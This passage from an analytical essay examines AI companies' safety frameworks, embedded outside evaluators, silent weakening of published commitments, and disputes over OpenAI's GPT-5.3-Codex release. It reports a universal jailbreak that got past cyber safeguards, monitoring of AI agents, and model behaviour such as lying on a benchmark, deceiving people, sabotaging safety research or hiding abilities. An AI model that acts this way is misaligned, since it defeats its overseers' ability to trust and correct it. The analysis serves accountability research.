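- The careless company expects to pay $10 million + 40% × $500 million = $210 million, so it doesn't.

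If companies could suppress nine in ten damaging findings, the careless company's expected cost would fall to $30 million, and it would invite assessors too. The signal's value therefore depends heavily on what a company can remove from the final report.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave a team of six its own equipment and office space, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm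 Accenture.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them published detailed terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
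| Subject | Risk assessments of the company | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Redactions | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
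| Can it tell readers that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's two other assessors have different jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

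Anthropic soon used its redaction rights. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described the important ones in a table, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR that the missing evidence supports its conclusions.

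The report still seems to have had a downside for Anthropic. It prompted concern about how close AI companies are to automating their own research, and calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have chosen a different subject, though the news that Anthropic's models speed up its research also advertises those models.

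Before the METR team had started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not be a real check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research center that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw. METR also acknowledges that developers have given it free access to their models.

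The point about revocation is strong, since a company that can end an assessment when it goes badly risks less by starting one. But Anthropic could hardly expel METR unnoticed, and doing so would suggest that Anthropic had something to hide. The objection about social ties is harder to answer, because friendly assessors might miss or soften a finding without leaving a redaction that readers could see.

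OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is an important gap because the break-in at Hugging Face involved internal models. The complete findings will go to OpenAI's safety committee, a committee of its parent foundation's board that oversees the company.

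Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

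Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right of redaction that does not let companies remove findings merely because they are unfavorable. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this than OpenAI's pilots are, at least in length and breadth of access. Apollo's published terms are the clearest about unfavorable findings.

### Why OpenAI matched Anthropic so quickly

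Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the original pledge in an essay, which *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it the same day, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

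Altman could have learned from OpenAI's own experience, but not from the results of Anthropic's program, which didn't start for another month. METR and Redwood had just investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI, and METR had earlier worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. This could explain why OpenAI was willing to have assessors, but not why Altman said so on that particular day.

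The wording shows some evidence of imitation. Amodei and Altman both promised "employee-like" access, but OpenAI then signed agreements that didn't provide it, so it seems to have copied the phrase without adopting the practice.

Competition for reputation best explains how quickly OpenAI made its promise. Once Anthropic had offered to let assessors in, outsiders might have wondered why OpenAI hadn't. A promise was enough to remove that contrast and took almost no immediate effort. OpenAI followed through two months later, but did less than it had promised. Some of the delay and shortfall may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had to negotiate with four organizations, while Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the past year.

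Government pressure may have affected the November agreements too. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the White House commitment to outside audits on 29 September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling that commitment and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Altman made that pledge more than two weeks before the White House commitment, so the commitment can't explain it.

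Outside assessment may now lose its value as a signal, as publishing a framework did. Six companies have promised the White House that they will undergo it, and Illinois's law requires an independent audit every year. The terms a company accepts will be more informative than its agreement to be assessed, and the companies already disagree about those terms. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google favors annual audits by established firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. A careless company with an undemanding process could pass that audit fairly easily. Anthropic's proposals include assigning assessors at random, which would make it harder for a company to pick a sympathetic one, although Anthropic chose its own assessor, METR.

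## Whether conduct follows the published text

An audit of whether a company followed its own process would catch a company that ignores its framework, but not one that follows a framework that does nothing to make its models safer. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization ignores its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it follows a policy that doesn't work. They argued that demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to act on their policies, and they expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as a result.

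### An ignored limit and a leaky safeguard

xAI's limit on dishonesty is an example of the first kind. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's defense was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, objected that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

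xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That model met the limit, but it is hard to believe that lying 49% of the time is much safer than lying 51% of the time. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of the change.

OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks may be an example of the second kind. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it put in place the safeguards against misuse that its framework required. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and restricted accounts that looked dangerous. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a universal jailbreak, a message that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak worked on 77.8%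 of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

That sounds damning, but 200 tries is a lot. If every try had the same chance p of working, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.778

and p is about 0.75%, so an attacker would need around 130 tries on average. (In reality some requests were probably much easier than others.) An attacker who repeats a forbidden request that often gives OpenAI many chances to notice and close the account. OpenAI made a similar argument for releasing the model. Whether its safeguards reduce the risk therefore depends on how reliably it catches such people, and outsiders can't measure that.

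The problem is not specific to OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time, and that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain. It is also uncertain how well the companies' internal monitoring works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. The company is carrying out its monitoring, but almost all of the protection depends on other AI models choosing the right records for staff to read.

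### Tracing 710 commitments

A company can also make its policy match its conduct by rewriting the policy. Zhu's study measures how easily an outsider could notice such a change.

Zhu collected 43 files of framework text from the twelve developers, including nine that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. In one of these replacements, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones.

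Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted any statement that committed a developer to a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was involved, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

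Zhu then read the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether someone who had read only that account would know about the change. An announced change is one the reader would know about, including its direction. A partially announced change is one where the account names the subject but not what happened to it. A silent change is one that the account doesn't identify at all. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

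strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. Of these, 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

OpenAI made one of the silent changes. In its first framework, it promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. Microsoft only partially announced its change from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but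 not that the discussions could become half as frequent. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research used to give a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. The company removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

| Revision | Before or after SB 53 took effect | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Changed commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
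| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Before | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | After | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | After | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | After | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | After | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
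| Naver (comparison), 2024 to 2.0 | After | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partially announced. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which appears to be how cyberattacks dropped out of the policy.

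The best account of a document's changes is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0. Zhu counted those five as having no silent changes and left them out of the 64%, so the figure is somewhat unfair to Anthropic.

### How much did the frameworks weaken?

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

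The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as strengthening, weakenings make up only about 48% of all material changes. But a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision, and a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for a lost commitment to stop, so 48% isn't a better figure than 75%. It does show that the frameworks have gained commitments while others were weakened. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without those cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

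### Secrecy by specialization

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu considered two explanations.

The first possible explanation is structural secrecy, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a large organization people specialize, so nobody sees all the small departures from the rules at once. If this explains what a changelog omits, its writers would miss changes that strengthen the framework about as often as changes that weaken it.

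The second explanation is decoupling. An organization that maintains a formal structure for outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks decoupling fits better because, unlike structural secrecy, it predicts the difference between 70% and 52%.

Removals don't explain the gap, though they are easy to overlook because the new document contains nothing to describe. Weakenings that left a commitment in place were still silent 68% of the time. The gap also appears in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the probability of seven or more going in this direction would be 9/256, about 3.5%. But some of the margins are tiny. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the rates are 77% and 75%, and the second is based on only four strengthenings.

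On the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears, as developers did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all. With weakenings, however, they more often named the subject without making clear which way the commitment had changed. This is a milder form of decoupling than hiding the change, and probably harder for a critic to object to.

Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and suggests that changelog writers may simply be proud of the new features. Research on other industries supports this caution. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice for different reasons, and that some did so unintentionally.

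The study's main weakness is its coding. Apart from Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, every coder was a version of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The models agreed well about which changes were material, but less well about whether a developer had announced them. On the second question, two of them scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the more reliable of the two, but it drops to 49% if Zhu counts changed sections instead of individual commitments.

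The study also does not compare the frameworks with any other regulated document, so it does not show whether a strict rate of 64% is unusually high. The rate for banks' risk policies might be at least as high.

### Revisions after SB 53

SB 53 has required developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since it took effect in January 2026, but silent changes became more common afterward. The strict rate rose from 60% for the three earlier revisions to 67% for the five later ones, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. With xAI's revisions included, the share of changed commitments that got weaker fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

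This is very weak evidence about the law, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. SB 53 also requires companies to give reasons for a change but not to list what changed, so a company can explain a revision honestly without mentioning most of what it revised. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since they already have both versions.

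### The promises of 2023

Zhu's study compares documents with other documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct by checking whether companies kept earlier promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

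The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. Each company was scored on three indicators. Only five companies scored above zero and none satisfied all three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 10/48, or 20.8%.

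Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA were among the companies that scored zero, although all three published frameworks in February 2025 that include provisions for weight security. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of such security in practice. A company may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Meta also had less to protect, because it was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time.

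Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of eight of the same Western developers, and their ranking is very similar to the one these scores give, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). If frameworks were purely for show, there would be no reason to expect companies with stronger frameworks to have more evidence of keeping a different set of promises. But both studies relied on what companies publish, so a company that documents everything would do well in both, however it behaves.

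### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without all the safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the missing safeguards were for misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did apply the separate safeguards against misuse. California's SB 53 had been in force for five weeks, so failing to follow the framework could also have violated the law.

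OpenAI had already addressed the point in the model's system card, the safety report released with it. It wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but also that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes for one.

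The card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center found that the model still produced new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks in a separate set from the security company Irregular. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internally used models could not stop harm as it happened, and would not be adequate if the stricter requirement applied.

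Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

That last argument seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI originally meant. OpenAI announced its narrower reading in the same document that reported on the first model the broader reading would have covered. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company that can decide what its rules mean at that moment is not much constrained by them. California's attorney general declined to tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

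Google had a similar dispute that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and then that it had also done additional ones. Google may therefore have kept its promise, but outsiders could not have known that when the model came out.

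### Thresholds that changed what companies did

The same OpenAI release also shows a framework working. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards against misuse because the model was the first to pass all three of the tests that OpenAI used as warning signs. The safeguards had a commercial downside, since they would have made the model less useful to some legitimate customers. On difficult examples, between 63% and 76% of what OpenAI's second-stage monitor flagged was not high-risk.

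The next cyber threshold affected development as well as release. In August 2026, OpenAI published early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that new safeguards, including more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' reasoning, were guiding the pace of the company's work. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first Critical designation OpenAI had given any model.

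It is harder to say how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in, which would have given any company a reason to tighten security. In November it released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way without any cyber threshold. The framework probably mattered more for Astra, because it already named the danger and listed the required responses.

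Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress applies whether the company has observed an AI-driven speed-up or only expects one. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic had announced it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

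METR had been more critical in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, saying that the company had understated the acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase was likely due to AI helping with the research. Anthropic's statement came five days after METR published that estimate.

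METR's work may have prompted the statement, but the timing can't establish this, and Anthropic gave a different reason. The company was also preparing to go public, and misleading investors about something this important could have exposed it to lawsuits. Whatever the cause, Anthropic treated a threshold as met when it could have kept describing it as close but not yet met.

Meeting the threshold had limited direct consequences because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February, so crossing it did not by itself oblige the company to stop. The case is good evidence that a framework can make a company disclose something uncomfortable, but much weaker evidence that it can make one slow down.

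### How a policy for show can begin to bind

A company may publish a framework for appearance's sake and later have to follow it. Sociologists call this recoupling. In a 2010 study, Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where teachers had long worked much as they liked, whatever the official policies on accountability. Nobody had both the authority and the wish to enforce those policies until a new principal began to do so, and the teachers experienced the change as turmoil.

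Staff at an AI company could do the same. A framework needs people to run the tests and write the reports, and some of them will have taken the job because they care about the result. In an argument over a release date, they can cite a sentence the chief executive approved, which gives them a stronger position than their opinion alone.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, as recalling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have the capabilities in question. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The remark is usually taken as a criticism of strict commitments, and rightly, because a rule that attaches serious consequences to honest test results gives people a reason to skew them. But it also suggests that staff expected the company to act on the results, since a policy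 that was only for show would not have created that pressure.

Outside auditors can make a vague promise specific enough to check. Once Anthropic had defined accelerated progress, METR could assess whether it was happening and disagree with the company's answer. But an audit is limited by the text it checks against. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current version accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Gallagher adds that auditors would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework because, in Gallagher's view, the company designed it to be easy to pass.

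Before 2026, OpenAI could have settled an argument over an ambiguous clause in its *Preparedness Framework* by explaining what it had meant. SB 53 now requires the company to follow the framework it published, and courts can hold it to the wording even if it regrets it. A judge might give more weight to how an ordinary reader would understand a clause than to what OpenAI meant. In February, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but the April 2025 version was still the latest when Zhu completed the record in September, so the disputed wording was still in force.
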